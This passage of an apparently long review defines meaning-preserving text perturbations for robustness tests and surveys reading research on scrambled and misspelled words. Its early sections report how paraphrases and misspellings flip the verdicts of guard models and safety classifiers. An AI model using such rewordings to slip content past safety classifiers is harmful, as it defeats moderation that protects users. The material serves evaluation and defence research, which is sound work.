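# Defining meaning-preserving text perturbations with evidence from human reading

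## What it means for an altered text to keep its meaning

A text perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to the characters, spacing or word order of a text. Researchers perturb texts to test programs that classify them. A program that labels a sentence correctly but mislabels it when it contains a typo has a weakness that clean test data would not reveal. The test is fair only if the perturbation is meaning-preserving, meaning that a stated group of readers still understands the altered text to mean what the original meant. Psychologists who study reading have investigated whether people understand altered text this way since at least the 1970s.

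A program that sorts customer comments should label the sentence *The trial was a great success* as positive. Here are four altered versions of it.

- The trial was a great succses.
- The trail was a great success.
- The tairl was a graet scsecus.
- The trial was a greaaat success.

Most people would readily accept *succses* in a robustness test. *Trail* makes the comment about a footpath, although the change looks harmless and the comment is still positive. The jumbled version keeps all the letters of each word and leaves the first and last in place, but some readers will need a while to work out *scsecus*. *Greaaat* is easy to read, but it may be sarcastic, in which case the right label is negative.

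### The label that has to survive

A text safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Social platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI developers run them on the inputs and outputs of language models. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Google's long-running service for scoring online comments. For a current example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the classifiers around one of the company's language models as smaller AI systems that detect requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

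A traditional classifier learns from examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people label thousands of texts under a written policy and train the model on the result. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the texts under each label have in common. This training does not guarantee that a word and its misspelling get the same label.

Rewording a text can be enough to change whether a classifier counts it as safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report the safety scores that a guard model, a classifier that checks a language model's answers, gave to two polite refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos call the two sentences equivalent. Both are plainly harmless, which is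 enough for judging the classifier, although a strict reader could object that only the second hints at what was wrong with the request.

Pinneri and Louizos use sets of such paraphrases to compute a label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Across six guard models, the rate ranged from 36% to 75% for answers the model had confidently scored as unsafe, and stayed below 1% for those it had confidently scored as safe. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some labels may have flipped because the paraphrase changed the meaning.

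A robustness benchmark is a fixed collection of altered texts, each with the label that counts as correct, that anyone can use to score a model. Its builders change an original text *x*, whose correct label is *y*, into *x′*, keep *y* as the label, and count how often a model answers *y* when given *x′*. Keeping *y* is valid only if it is also the correct label of *x′*. Otherwise, a model loses a point for reading *x′* properly.

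Altered texts often fail to keep their meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark from 14 published methods for misleading language models and found that around 90% of the algorithmically altered texts either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. They also cite an earlier measurement in which only 65.5% of the altered sentences were valid. A model that understood every sentence in such a set would score 65.5%, and the set's builders would report errors in their own labels as a weakness in the model.

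The choice of measure can also hide changes in a classifier's output. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a study of moderation classifiers, defines robustness to mean that a minimal change to the input should not change the output much. It measures this as the difference between a classifier's average output on the original texts and its average output on the altered ones. If ten texts flip from safe to unsafe and ten others flip from unsafe to safe, that difference is zero. A flip rate would count all twenty, because it compares each text with its altered version.

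### Unnoticed, legible, same message, same label

Someone who says that a perturbation "changes nothing" may mean that nobody notices it, that readers can still make out the words, that the message is the same, or that the correct label is the same. A perturbation can meet some of these conditions but not others.

An altered word is legible if a literate reader can decipher it, even slowly. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) supplies a collection of human judgements for visually altered words. A change can go unnoticed and still leave the reader unable to recover the original word. If *trial* becomes *trail*, a reader who sees only the altered sentence finds ordinary English about a path and has no reason to look for another word. The change is obvious beside the original, so a definition of "unnoticed" must specify what the reader has to compare with. *Motivating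 the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls a change *indistinguishable* if nobody can detect it by comparison with the original, and an input *non-suspicious* if it merely looks real.

A reader can turn every scrambled string into a word and still not know which sentence was meant. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, quotes an example by Clive Tooth: "The sprehas had ponits and patles." The letters fit both *The sherpas had pitons and plates* and *The shapers had points and pleats*, and Tooth lists three more readings with rarer words.

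The message can also stay the same while the correct label changes. People can learn when to turn up from *The meeting is on Mnoday* just as well as from the correct spelling, but for a newspaper's classifier that sorts copy into clean and needing correction, the correct label changes from clean to needing correction. Safety labels can change in the same way, since a platform could decide to forbid disguised spellings as such. The correct label always depends on a policy. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating, which most other sites would have no reason to flag.

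An unchanged label also doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged, as the *trail* sentence illustrates. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, formally distinguishes label preservation, a relation between the labels *y* and *y′*, from meaning preservation, a relation between the texts *x* and *x′*. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an example that preserves neither, in which an algorithm turned a complaint into praise by replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

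Scoring a classifier strictly requires only that an altered text keep its label. Requiring it to keep its message is still useful in practice, because the original and altered texts then have the same label under any policy that depends only on content, including policies not yet written. A check of the label alone has to be repeated for every new policy.

Sameness of message comes in degrees as well. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose that people rate an original and its altered version from 0 to 5. A 2 means that some key information differs, a 3 that only details do. A 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural, which is where a sentence with a legible typo belongs, and a 5 requires both sentences to be well formed. For tests of translation programs they combine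 two numbers between 0 and 1:

S = *s* + *d*

Here *s* is the similarity in meaning between the original and altered sentences, *d* is the fraction of translation quality that the program loses on the altered one, and S is their sum. An attack succeeds when S exceeds 1, which means it damaged the translation more than it damaged the sentence. If an alteration leaves *s* at 0.9 and *d* is 0.3, S is 1.2 and the program is at fault. If the alteration had cut *s* to 0.4, the same loss would give an S of 0.7, which would not show a fault in the program. The paper's example of a worthless test item is "he's very friendly" as an altered version of "he's very adversarial".

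### Respellings that add something

No definition neatly settles cases like *greaaat*. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) collected respellings that people use on social media. They write that users respell a word "without changing its original semantic meaning", but also that people often "add another layer of meaning" by doing so. In one of their examples, capitals in the middle of a political party's name make a rude shorter word stand out. Both descriptions fit this example, because the name still refers to the same party and hardly any reader will miss the insult.

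Le and colleagues also searched Twitter for tweets from November 2021. When they searched for one American party's name in its normal spelling, 67% of the tweets they found were negative. When they added the respellings to the search, 87% were. For *vaccine*, the figures were 46% and 61%. Angrier people may respell words more often and would have sounded negative in any spelling, so this does not prove that the spelling itself conveys hostility. Either way, a reader can learn something about the writer from the respelling.

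Respelling can also mark a group. Outsiders read *old skool* on a poster for a dance night as *old school*, while people who know the scene also learn what sort of music to expect. The definition of meaning-preserving therefore has to name its readers. As a working rule, such respellings are probably safe in a test whose labels depend on subject matter, such as whether a post is about music, and unsafe in one whose labels depend on attitude.

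### Small changes to images and to text

Much of the vocabulary of robustness testing comes from work on images, where it is easier to tell that an alteration has preserved the content. An image is a grid of numbers, and researchers found that slightly changing those numbers could make a classifier mislabel a picture that typically looked no different to a person. A cap on the total size of the changes is then used to guarantee that the content is the same. The cap is a crude measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one numerically. Still, the guarantee holds if the cap is low enough.

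Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between *e* and *s*. Michel and colleagues note that readers can generally see a change to even one character or word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) also observes that a slight change to a sentence can completely alter its true label, which slight noise in an image is unlikely to do. Researchers have therefore had to choose what "imperceptible" should mean for text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts attacks by that choice, into those that try to hide the change visually and those that try to preserve the meaning.

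The closest text equivalent of a pixel measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Changing *trial* to *trail* takes two substitutions, *a* for *i*, which gives *traal*, and then *i* for the second *a*. No single edit is enough, so the distance is 2. *Success* to *succses* also takes two substitutions, and *great* to *greaaat* takes two insertions. By this measure, all three altered sentences are equally far from the original, though *succses* keeps the message, *trail* changes the subject and *greaaat* may turn praise into mockery.

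Le and colleagues still use the measure because they know of no automatic way to compare the meaning of a misspelt string with that of a word. They combine it with a code for how a word sounds and use the two together as a proxy for sameness of meaning. Their default settings allow up to three edits between words that share their first two characters and their sound code. Codes of this type mostly ignore vowels, so *trail* would presumably pass as a respelling of *trial*.

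The changes a test should allow depend on who would make them. A threat model specifies what an adversary wants, knows and may change, and people test a system against it. The adversary may know the classifier's inner workings, or may only be able to submit texts and see the labels. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. They describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Readers of written messages will often tolerate odd spelling in the same way if they can understand the message. Typing mistakes involve no adversary, so a test for them should use mistakes that people actually make.

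### The Cambridge email

A paragraph that spread online in September 2003 gave many people their idea of how much disorder a reader can handle. Its unknown author claimed, in jumbled spelling, that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are" as long as the first and last letters are in place, because people read a word as a whole. Most versions credit the finding to Cambridge University. People still share the paragraph, and *Sramcbled wrods* (Stollznow, 2026) discusses it under its popular name, "typoglycemia".

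Davis heard of the paragraph on 16 September, when a journalist was calling around to find its source. He works in a Cambridge unit with a large language group, but he knew of nobody in the city doing such research. A copy that Dan Q posted two days later in *Dsixeyla For Bneingers* (2003) mentions only "an Elingsh uinervtisy", so people may have added Cambridge as the paragraph spread. Davis eventually traced the idea to a letter that Graham Rawlinson sent to *New Scientist* in 1999, recalling a doctoral thesis at Nottingham. Rawlinson wrote that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one rapid reader had noticed only four or five errors in a whole page.

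Rawlinson's (1976) thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, was more careful than the email. He ran 16 experiments, or about 36 counting their parts, on adults and children. In one condition he kept only the first and last letter of each word in place, which is the email's rule. In others he kept two letters at each end, kept the first four, or replaced the middle letters with x's. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely without regard to their position, and that they can recognize a word from a sufficient sample of its letters, even misplaced ones. This explanation relies mainly on letters, so it is hard to reconcile with the email's claim that we read the word as a whole. Reviewers turned down the papers he wrote from the thesis, which remained unpublished.

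As a general rule the email's claim is false, and it takes only a few words to see it. MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later page that Davis wrote with Dennis Norris, offers "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which obeys the rule to the letter and is much harder going. Stollznow does something similar with a line of Shakespeare, though *Salhal* for *Shall* has picked up an extra *a*. (The email is no purer. Its *rscheearch* is two letters longer than *research*.)

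The original paragraph is easy to read partly because the rule cannot change words of two or three letters, which include most of the small grammatical words that hold a sentence together. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words are intact. It also helps that many of the longer words have only neighbouring letters swapped and that the text is fairly predictable. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, found that swapped letters always slowed people down, even under conditions not much harsher than these.

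## How experiments measure the reading of damaged words

Rayner and colleagues timed people as they read. Other researchers have recorded whether people accept a damaged word as a word, whether a glimpse of it helps them with the next word on the screen, whether they can name the original, and whether they can answer a question about the text. The same damaged word can produce good results on one of these measures and poor results on another. Anyone who justifies a robustness test with a finding from reading research therefore needs to know which measure produced it.

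### Word or not a word?

In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not, as fast as possible. The computer records their response times and errors. The correct answer for an altered word is "not a word", and researchers use the times and errors to measure how hard it is to give that answer. They usually compare two ways of altering the same base word (the correctly spelled original). For example, *gadren* swaps two letters of *garden*, while *gatsen* replaces the same two letters. People are slower to reject *gadren* and more often wrongly accept it as a word. The transposed-letter effect is this greater tendency to mistake a string with swapped letters for its base word.

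Most of these experiments show isolated words on an otherwise empty screen, although people mostly read sentences. *Single Word Reading in the Real World* (Mirault and Grainger, 2021) instead used road signs, where isolated words are normal. In the study, 68 French speakers aged 18 to 69 did a simulated drive online, on their own computers. In each trial, the car moved along a motorway at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) towards a blue sign showing one string, and the participant pressed an arrow key to say whether the string was a word. Each participant saw 50 strings with two neighbouring inner letters swapped, 50 with two letters replaced, and 50 real words.

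Participants wrongly accepted 15.6% of the swapped strings and 1.5% of the replaced ones when the base word was related to driving, compared with 11.3% and 1.1% for other base words. They took longer to correctly reject swapped strings than replaced ones, by 96 milliseconds for driving words and 68 milliseconds for the others. The laboratory effect therefore also appeared with a moving display and a mixed group of readers. Mirault and Grainger had expected the motorway to make people accept more of the damaged driving words, but the difference between the two groups of words was not significant. They suspect that too few of their words were ones a driver would expect to see on a sign.

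The same error rates mean that people caught well over 80% of the swaps. They were looking for non-words, which made up two-thirds of what they saw, and a driver looking for an exit would presumably miss more. Even so, this is poor support for the idea that a swap goes unnoticed. A reader can also notice a swap and still recognize the word. Someone who presses "not a word" at *hihgway* may know that the intended word is *highway*, but the task doesn't record whether they do.

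### A glimpse before the word

In masked priming, a row of hash marks appears for half a second, followed by the altered string (the prime) in lower case for about 50 milliseconds and then an intact word (the target) in capitals. The participant decides whether the target, not the prime, is a word. Experimenters usually do not mention the prime, and participants can seldom identify it. If people respond to JUDGE faster after *jugde* than after *jupte*, then *jugde* helped them more. Fernández-López, Lupker and colleagues point out in *Unpacking the Sandwich* that many of these effects are only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The responses themselves typically take more than half a second.

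Researchers have therefore looked for more sensitive versions. In 2009, the psychologists Stephen Lupker and Colin Davis introduced sandwich priming, in which the target flashes up for about 33 milliseconds before the prime, as in JUDGE, *jugde*, JUDGE. In another version, the same-different task, the participant sees a reference word for about a second, then the prime, then the target, and says whether the target matches the reference. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* reports one experiment of this type, in which people answered about 4 milliseconds more slowly after a swapped-letter prime than after the word itself, but about 18 milliseconds faster than after a prime with replaced letters.

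Whether an experiment finds priming can depend on which version of the priming task it uses. In *A backwards glance at words*, Davis and Lupker (2017) reversed all the letters between the first and last, so that COMPUTER became *cetupmor*. Compared with unrelated strings that had the same end letters, such as *cifagnar*, the reversed primes sped up responses by 4 milliseconds in ordinary masked priming, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, by 23 in sandwich priming and by 29 in the same-different task. The masked and sandwich priming experiments used the same words and primes. A single experiment that finds no priming is therefore weak evidence that a string is unlike its base word.

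### A good prime that is hard to read

When Lupker and Davis tried out the sandwich method in 2009, they used some badly scrambled primes from an earlier experiment by Guerrera and Forster. Every successive pair of letters had changed places, which turns SIDEWALK into *isedawkl*. In ordinary masked priming, these strings gave a non-significant advantage of 7 milliseconds over unrelated primes such as *pylinder*. In sandwich priming the advantage was around 40 milliseconds. Lupker, Spinelli and Davis (2019), in *Masked Form Priming as a Function of Letter Position*, give *avacitno* as another example and remark that it is quite difficult to work out consciously which word it comes from. (It is *vacation*.)

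A string can speed up recognition of a word that people struggle to find in it, because priming and reading are different tasks. Someone who meets *avacitno* in a text has to use its eight letters to identify one word out of tens of thousands. In a priming experiment, the target VACATION appears a moment after the string, correctly spelled, and the participant responds to the target. The prime only has to make VACATION a little easier to recognize than an unrelated string would. It may do the same for a dozen other words, and it need not help VACATION the most.

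In sandwich priming, the prime has even less to do, because the target has already appeared on the screen. On Lupker and Davis's account, a related prime helps to maintain the activity that this first flash started. In the same-different task, participants know the word before the trial properly begins. So the versions in which the worst scrambles work as primes are also the ones that give participants the word beforehand.

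A priming effect is also a difference between two average response times, so it can grow when responses after related primes get faster or when responses after unrelated primes get slower. Fernández-López and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the related prime was the target word itself. Priming grew from 40 milliseconds with the ordinary method to 79 with the sandwich method. Responses after the related prime became 26 milliseconds faster and responses after an unrelated prime became 13 milliseconds slower, so the slowdown accounted for a third of the increase. In their newer experiments, the sandwich method did not speed up responses after primes with two replaced letters, but the measured effect of those primes still grew because responses in the comparison condition slowed down.

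Priming may not depend on the letters that matter most to someone trying to work out a damaged word. The first letter is often the most useful clue. For example, *?udge* could be *judge*, *fudge* or *budge*, while *j?dge* and *ju?ge* can only be *judge*. To make primes, Lupker and colleagues replaced two letters of words like HOCKEY at the beginning (*jnckey*), in the middle (*hojney*) or at the end (*hockjn*). Primes that kept both end letters had no clear advantage over primes that had lost the first two letters in any of the three versions of the task. Primes damaged at the end were the most effective.

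One weakness of this argument is that the researchers judged only informally that *avacitno* is hard to read. Davis and Lupker's remark that a sentence full of reversed words (*cgdirbmae eiaml* for *Cambridge email*) is "somewhat harder to read" than the famous paragraph is also an informal judgement. Given enough time, many people would probably solve *avacitno*, in which case it counts as legible. But the argument holds even if the string can be deciphered, because the participants never had to name the word, so their response times don't show whether they could have. Masked priming scores the similarity between a string and a word that the experimenter has picked. This is useful for ranking kinds of damage, but it doesn't prove that a text has kept its meaning.

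### From *jugde* to COURT

A prime might help people recognize JUDGE merely because it contains the right letters. To get closer to meaning, researchers from the universities of Valencia and Western Ontario changed the target to COURT in a set of experiments in the early 2000s. *Jugde* and COURT share only one letter, so if seeing *jugde* helps people recognize COURT faster, the help has to come through the word *judge* and its association with courts.

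The first experiment had 120 students and 120 targets, including COURT. Each prime appeared for 40 milliseconds, followed by hash marks for another 40. Compared with unrelated primes of the same kind, correctly spelled primes like *judge* sped up responses by 14.5 milliseconds, and primes with two letters swapped, like *jugde*, sped them up by 11. The 3-millisecond speedup from primes with one letter replaced, like *judpe*, was not statistically significant.

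The effect depended on where the swap was. Primes with the last two letters swapped, like *judeg*, produced an effect of 5 milliseconds in a second experiment and 3 in each of two more, none of them significant. One of those experiments also repeated the inner swaps with the same 36 students and found an effect of 15 milliseconds. At face value, an inner swap lets a reader get to the associations of *judge* almost as well as the correct spelling does, at least briefly.

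The contrast with replaced letters is less secure than it looks. In the first experiment, the overall test for a difference between the kinds of prime just missed significance. Among the students who saw ordinary non-words in the task, responses took 644 milliseconds after related primes like *jugde* and 645 after related primes like *judpe*. The priming effects differed because responses after the unrelated primes in the two conditions took 656 and 651 milliseconds. The researchers reasonably defended these controls by noting that they had re-paired the same primes and targets. But a one-millisecond difference between the related conditions is weak evidence that one misspelling conveys meaning and the other does not. Bourassa and Besner had already found a 7-millisecond effect in 1998 for single replaced letters, with *oceln* before WAVES, so such strings may well convey some meaning.

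Avons, Russo and colleagues (2009), in *Associative and repetition priming with the repeated masked prime technique*, raise a more general doubt: masked priming between associated words may happen only on trials where the participant becomes aware of the prime. This could explain why the priming is hard to detect and tends to grow when the prime stays on the screen longer. It would be a problem for a theory of unconscious reading, but it matters less here, because a student who consciously noticed *jugde* and thought of judges has still understood it.

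A bigger problem for studying meaning is that the effect is unspecific. *Jury* would presumably speed up responses to COURT as well, but a reader who takes a sentence about a judge to be about a jury has misunderstood it.

### Following the eyes

Eye tracking comes closer to ordinary reading. People read whole sentences while a camera records where their eyes rest, for how long, and how often they go back to a word. Researchers measure how much an alteration disrupts reading by the extra time, fixations or errors it causes compared with normal text. In the simplest design, the misspelling stays in the sentence throughout.

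A second design relies on readers picking up letters from the next word before they look at it. In English, they can identify letters up to about six or seven places to the right of where they are looking. The experimenter sets an invisible boundary in front of a chosen word and displays an altered version of it. When the reader's eyes cross the boundary, the computer replaces the altered version with the correct word. Vision is blurred while the eyes jump, so readers usually don't notice the change.

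In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) had 100 adults read 60 sentences in which the preview of a word such as *monkey* was either the word itself or the word with two letters swapped (*mnokey*) or replaced (*markey*). Swapped previews disrupted recognition of the word less than replaced ones did. The readers also took many tests, including spelling, vocabulary and working memory, but their scores explained very little of the variation in this effect between readers.

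The preview method has the same main limitation as priming, because the reader always ends up looking at the correct word. It shows what information people can use from a word before their eyes reach it. The first design, in which the text stays damaged, is a better model for a robustness test because a misspelled comment stays misspelled while people read it.

Lupker and colleagues have a reservation about sentence reading that applies to both designs. The first letter of the next word is the easiest to see before the eyes reach it, so damage to that letter may slow reading simply because the reader got a misleading preview. This effect complicates tests of theories about how the mind codes letters, but it belongs in a measure of how much a misspelling slows real readers.

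Eye movements cannot show how a reader understood a sentence. Readers have little reason to slow down at *The trail was a great success*, even if the writer meant *trial*. They may also pause for a long time at *scsecus* and still correctly read it as *success*.

### Asking for the word, and for the message

The most direct way to test whether people can recover a word is to ask them to say it. *From Grapheme to Phonological Output*, a study of adults who stutter, presented scrambled words one at a time and asked participants to rearrange the letters in their heads and say the result aloud. They had one attempt at each word and no time limit, although the researchers encouraged them to be quick. A string's recovery rate is the share of people who name the right word.

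A task without a deadline suits the definition of legible, which allows for slow readers. It probably overstates how legible the string is by a little, because participants know that the letters are out of order and that they spell an English word, while readers of a real message aren't told this. Naming words also differs from understanding a sentence, as the *sprehas* example showed.

A comprehension question tests whether readers understood the message. If *trial* is misspelled in *The trail was a great success*, one could ask whether the writer was pleased with a path or an experiment. The answer would reveal a misreading that reading times would probably miss, provided people can't answer the question from the undamaged words or general knowledge alone.

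*Misspelled‐Word Reading Modulates Late Cortical Dynamics* (You, Saranpää and colleagues, 2025) tested how people read single misspelled words. The researchers took common Finnish nouns of seven or eight letters and replaced none, one, two or three of the inner letters, keeping every string pronounceable. Each string stayed on the screen for 600 milliseconds while participants tried to think of the original word. In one trial out of ten, a sentence missing its first word followed, and participants had three seconds to decide whether the word they had inferred could fill the gap. The paper's English example is *mystygy*, for *mystery*, followed by something like "fascinates the imagination". The results come from the 23 participants whose data the researchers kept.

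| Letters replaced | Correct answers | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 1,220 ms |
| 1 | 85.2% | 1,271 ms |
| 2 | 67.8% | 1,431 ms |
| 3 | 49.9% | 1,502 ms |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and participants beat that by 36.4 percentage points when the words were intact. They kept nearly all of that advantage with one letter replaced, about half with two, and none with three. Replacing one letter did slow them down, so a change can preserve meaning and still make reading slower.

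The task was made easier by the sentence, which could help people work out the word, and a vague idea of the meaning would often have been enough for a correct yes or no. But replacing three letters made it harder, because other Finnish words were then always as close to the string as the intended one. Even a perfect speller could not have been sure of the answer.

The result for one replaced letter casts doubt on priming as a test of meaning. Primes like *judpe* had almost no effect on words like COURT, yet the Finnish readers understood words with one replaced letter about as well as intact ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because the languages, word lengths and tasks differed, and the Finnish readers had far longer to look at the words.

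You and colleagues also measured magnetic signals from the participants' brains. Words with one or two replaced letters produced clearly different activity from intact words only from about 500 milliseconds after they appeared, by which time readers have typically recognized a normal word. Working out a misspelling thus seems to depend heavily on late processing, while masked priming is mainly used to study the first moments. The researchers contrast their task with masked priming and call theirs a direct estimate of how well people retrieve the meaning.

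The table sets each method against three of the things that "changes nothing" can mean.

| Method | Unnoticed | Legible | Same message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | Partly: counts altered strings that people accept as words | No: nobody has to name the word | No |
| Masked priming, base word as target | No: the masks hide the prime | No: measures similarity to a given word | No |
| Masked priming, associated word as target | No: the masks hide the prime | No | Weak evidence that related meanings became active |
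| Eye tracking, misspelling stays in the sentence | Indirectly: a change that costs no time may have escaped notice | Indirectly: measures the cost of reading on | No, unless questions follow |
| Eye tracking, altered preview | No: the correct word replaces it | No: measures early use of letters | No |
| Naming the original word | No: participants expect damage | Yes: gives the recovery rate | Only for the single word |
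| Comprehension question | No | Indirectly | Yes, for the content the question covers |

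## Swapped letters

A swap keeps every letter of a word but puts two of them in the wrong place. Rayner and colleagues measured how such swaps affect reading when the misspellings stay on the screen. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The altered versions had two letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words. The swap was inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

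| Swap | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation | Fixations that went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms | 15.0% |
| Inner letters | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms | 17.6% |
| Last letters | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms | 17.5% |
| First letters | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms | 21.5% |

Reading speed fell by 11% with inner swaps (12% in the paper), by 26% with swaps at the end and by 36% with swaps at the beginning. In normal sentences, the students took about 235 milliseconds per word. If the altered words account for all the lost time, each inner swap added roughly 70 milliseconds, each swap at the end 205 and each swap at the beginning 330. More of the added time came from extra fixations than from longer ones. With swaps at the end, for example, readers made 21% more fixations, but the average fixation was only 4% longer.

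Rayner and colleagues consider these figures underestimates of what jumbled text can cost, because they left the short words and the grammatical words intact.

### A few words they did not understand

The students answered a comprehension question after 30% of the sentences, and their answers were highly accurate. Yet half of the students said they had not understood a few words.

The accurate answers are good evidence that the sentences kept their message, but weaker evidence about individual words. One sentence was about a boy who could not solve a problem and asked for help. Someone who made out only "the boy", "not" and "for help" could still answer a question about whether he needed help.

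The students probably failed to understand only a small number of words. The sentence about the boy has four altered words, so each student must have read a couple of hundred in the whole experiment. If a student failed to understand a few of them, the failure rate would be perhaps one or two per cent. The true rate may be higher, because people can only report the failures they notice, and a reader may not notice mistaking one word for another that fits the sentence. The paper also doesn't specify which swaps caused the trouble. Swaps at the beginning seem the most likely cause, because they slowed reading so much. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, a later experiment with swaps in the same three positions, identified the problem words by having participants go through the same sentences again after the eye tracking and circle the words they did not understand.

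Even a failure rate of one or two per cent can matter in a robustness test, because a label often depends on a single word. A reader who can't make out the last word of *The trial was a great success* doesn't know whether the trial succeeded. The Durham results support using inner swaps in general, but test builders still have to check the words that decide the label.

### First, last and inner letters

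*Probelm*, *problme* and *rpoblem* are each two substitutions away from *problem*, so a benchmark that limits only the number of edits would treat them as equally mild. By the estimate above, however, *rpoblem* slowed the Durham students by more than four times as much as *probelm*.

In a 2008 study with Sarah White as first author, the same four researchers again found the longest reading times for swaps at the beginning of a word. Swaps also slowed reading more in rare words than in common ones. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* adds, in its summary of this work, that the effect appeared only in total reading time, which includes any later return to the word. Some of the slowdown may therefore occur when readers go back to a word they failed to identify at first.

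In their second experiment, White and her colleagues prevented readers from seeing the next word before their eyes reached it. Swaps at the beginning of a word were still the most disruptive, so a misleading preview cannot be the only reason the first letter matters. This partly answers Lupker and colleagues' reservation about sentence reading.

The disruption seems to come more from moving the first letter than from disorder near the start of the word. Pagan, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) found that swapping the first and third letters disrupted readers most, and swapping the second and third disrupted them least. In the Durham experiment, inner swaps near the start of a word, as in *slove*, also disrupted readers no more than inner swaps near its end, as in *probelm*.

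The last letter also has some special importance. In *Assessing the Influence of Letter Position in Reading Connected Texts*, people looked for a particular letter while reading a text. They detected it most easily at the beginning of a word, but the final letter's role became clear only in experiments with swapped letters. The paper suggests the two ends of a word may matter for different reasons.

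Inner swaps slow readers least and are also the hardest to notice. Perea and Lupker, in *Transposed-letter confusability effects in masked form priming*, cite experiments from 1979 and 1981 in which people mistook altered strings for the original words especially often when the swap was in the middle.

### Letters further apart

Swapped letters can also be further apart in a word. In *Reading transposed text*, Blythe, Johnson and colleagues (2014) varied the distance between them. They changed *ligament* to *liagment* by swapping adjacent letters, to *limagent* by swapping letters with one letter between them, and to *lieamgnt* by swapping letters with two between them. People read sentences containing such strings while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and reading times rose with the distance between the swapped letters.

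The three examples differ in the types of letters swapped as well as the distance between them. *Liagment* and *lieamgnt* each swap a consonant with a vowel, while *limagent* swaps two consonants, which is usually the milder change. If the examples are typical, strings like *limagent* were still slower to read than strings like *liagment*, so distance probably slows reading in its own right.

Participants also saw the altered words one at a time and had to tell them apart from non-words. Unlike in the usual lexical decision task, they were supposed to recognize *ligament* in *limagent*. They did particularly badly when there was a letter between the two swapped ones. This task comes closer to measuring legibility than ordinary lexical decision does, because someone who can't tell *limagent* from a meaningless string has not recovered the word.

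Blythe and colleagues conclude that readers cope with misplaced letters by relying on a meaningful sentence and on the chance to look at a word more than once. A benchmark that swaps distant letters is therefore easier to defend if it uses full sentences rather than search queries or product names, where a word may have little or no context.

Swapping letters that aren't adjacent still leaves a clear resemblance to the base word. Perea and Lupker tested this in Spanish with masked priming in *Can CANISO activate CASINO?* Primes like *caniso*, which swaps the *s* and *n* of *casino*, sped up responses to CASINO by about 20 milliseconds compared with primes like *caviro*, which replaces those two letters. *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms* reports, in a summary of earlier priming work, that the advantage of swapped over replaced letters shrinks as more letters separate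 the pair.

### Consonants and vowels

Perea and Lupker found that *cisano*, which swaps the vowels *a* and *i* in *casino*, primed CASINO no better than *cesuno*, which replaces them. In lexical decision, people wrongly accepted strings like *caniso*, which swaps two consonants, as words more often than strings like *cisano*, and took longer to correctly reject them. Lupker, Perea and Davis found the same in English in 2008. Readers are thus more likely to overlook two swapped consonants than two swapped vowels, at least when another letter separates them.

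Exchanging a consonant with a vowel raises a different problem. In their second experiment, Blythe and colleagues compared neighbouring swaps of two consonants (*ssytem*), two vowels (*faeture*) and one of each (*fromat*). The mixed swaps slowed people down most, both in sentences and with isolated words. (*Ssytem* is an odd example of a consonant swap, because the *y* in *system* sounds like a vowel.)

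By contrast, *The impact of consonant-vowel transpositions on masked priming effects* (2020) compared swaps of a neighbouring consonant and vowel with another kind of neighbouring swap in Italian and English, and found no difference in masked priming. According to the paper, this supports models in which the code for a word's letters doesn't depend on whether they are consonants or vowels.

Both results could be right. In a priming experiment, the correct word appears immediately after the misspelled one, but someone reading *fromat* in a sentence never sees *format* and has to work it out, perhaps by sounding out a string whose first syllable is now *fro*. If the mixed swap disrupts reading at that later stage, a priming experiment would not detect it. The reading times are the better guide for a robustness test, because people who read a misspelled comment also have to work out the intended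 words.

### Sunshine with a letter out of place

Many long words consist of smaller meaningful parts called morphemes. *Sunshine* is *sun* plus *shine*, and *teacher* is *teach* plus *-er*. A swap can exchange letters within one morpheme or across the boundary between two.

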